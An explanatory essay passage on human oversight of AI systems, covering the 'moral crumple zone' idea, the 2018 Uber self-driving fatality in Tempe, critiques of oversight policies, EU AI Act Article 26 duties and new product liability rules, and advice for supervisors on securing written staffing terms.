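A company can name a supervisor, give her a stop button and blame her when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a supervisor a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The supervisor absorbs blame instead, and protects the company and its technology.

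In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that the job produces. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

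Critics also argue that human oversight can make an unsafe system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that policies require, and that these policies give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". On this view, before an organisation relies on human overseers, it should have to show that they catch errors.

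Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Organisations that don't can be fined. A care home that puts an untrained night porter in charge of a high-risk robot has broken the law, whatever his job description says. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a maker whose defective product injures someone can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a supervisor also made a mistake.

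This reply works well against companies that give the job to someone untrained or powerless, but less well when a trained supervisor has too much to watch. Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own resources and sets no minimum staffing level, maximum shift length or limit on the number of systems per person. "Support" could include all of these, but until regulators or courts interpret the word, a care home can argue that a telephone helpline is enough.

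Before accepting the role, a supervisor can protect herself and the residents by asking her employer to state in writing how many systems she will cover, how quickly she must respond and who will replace her during breaks. If the employer then gives her six robots instead of the agreed two, she can show that the employer made that decision.
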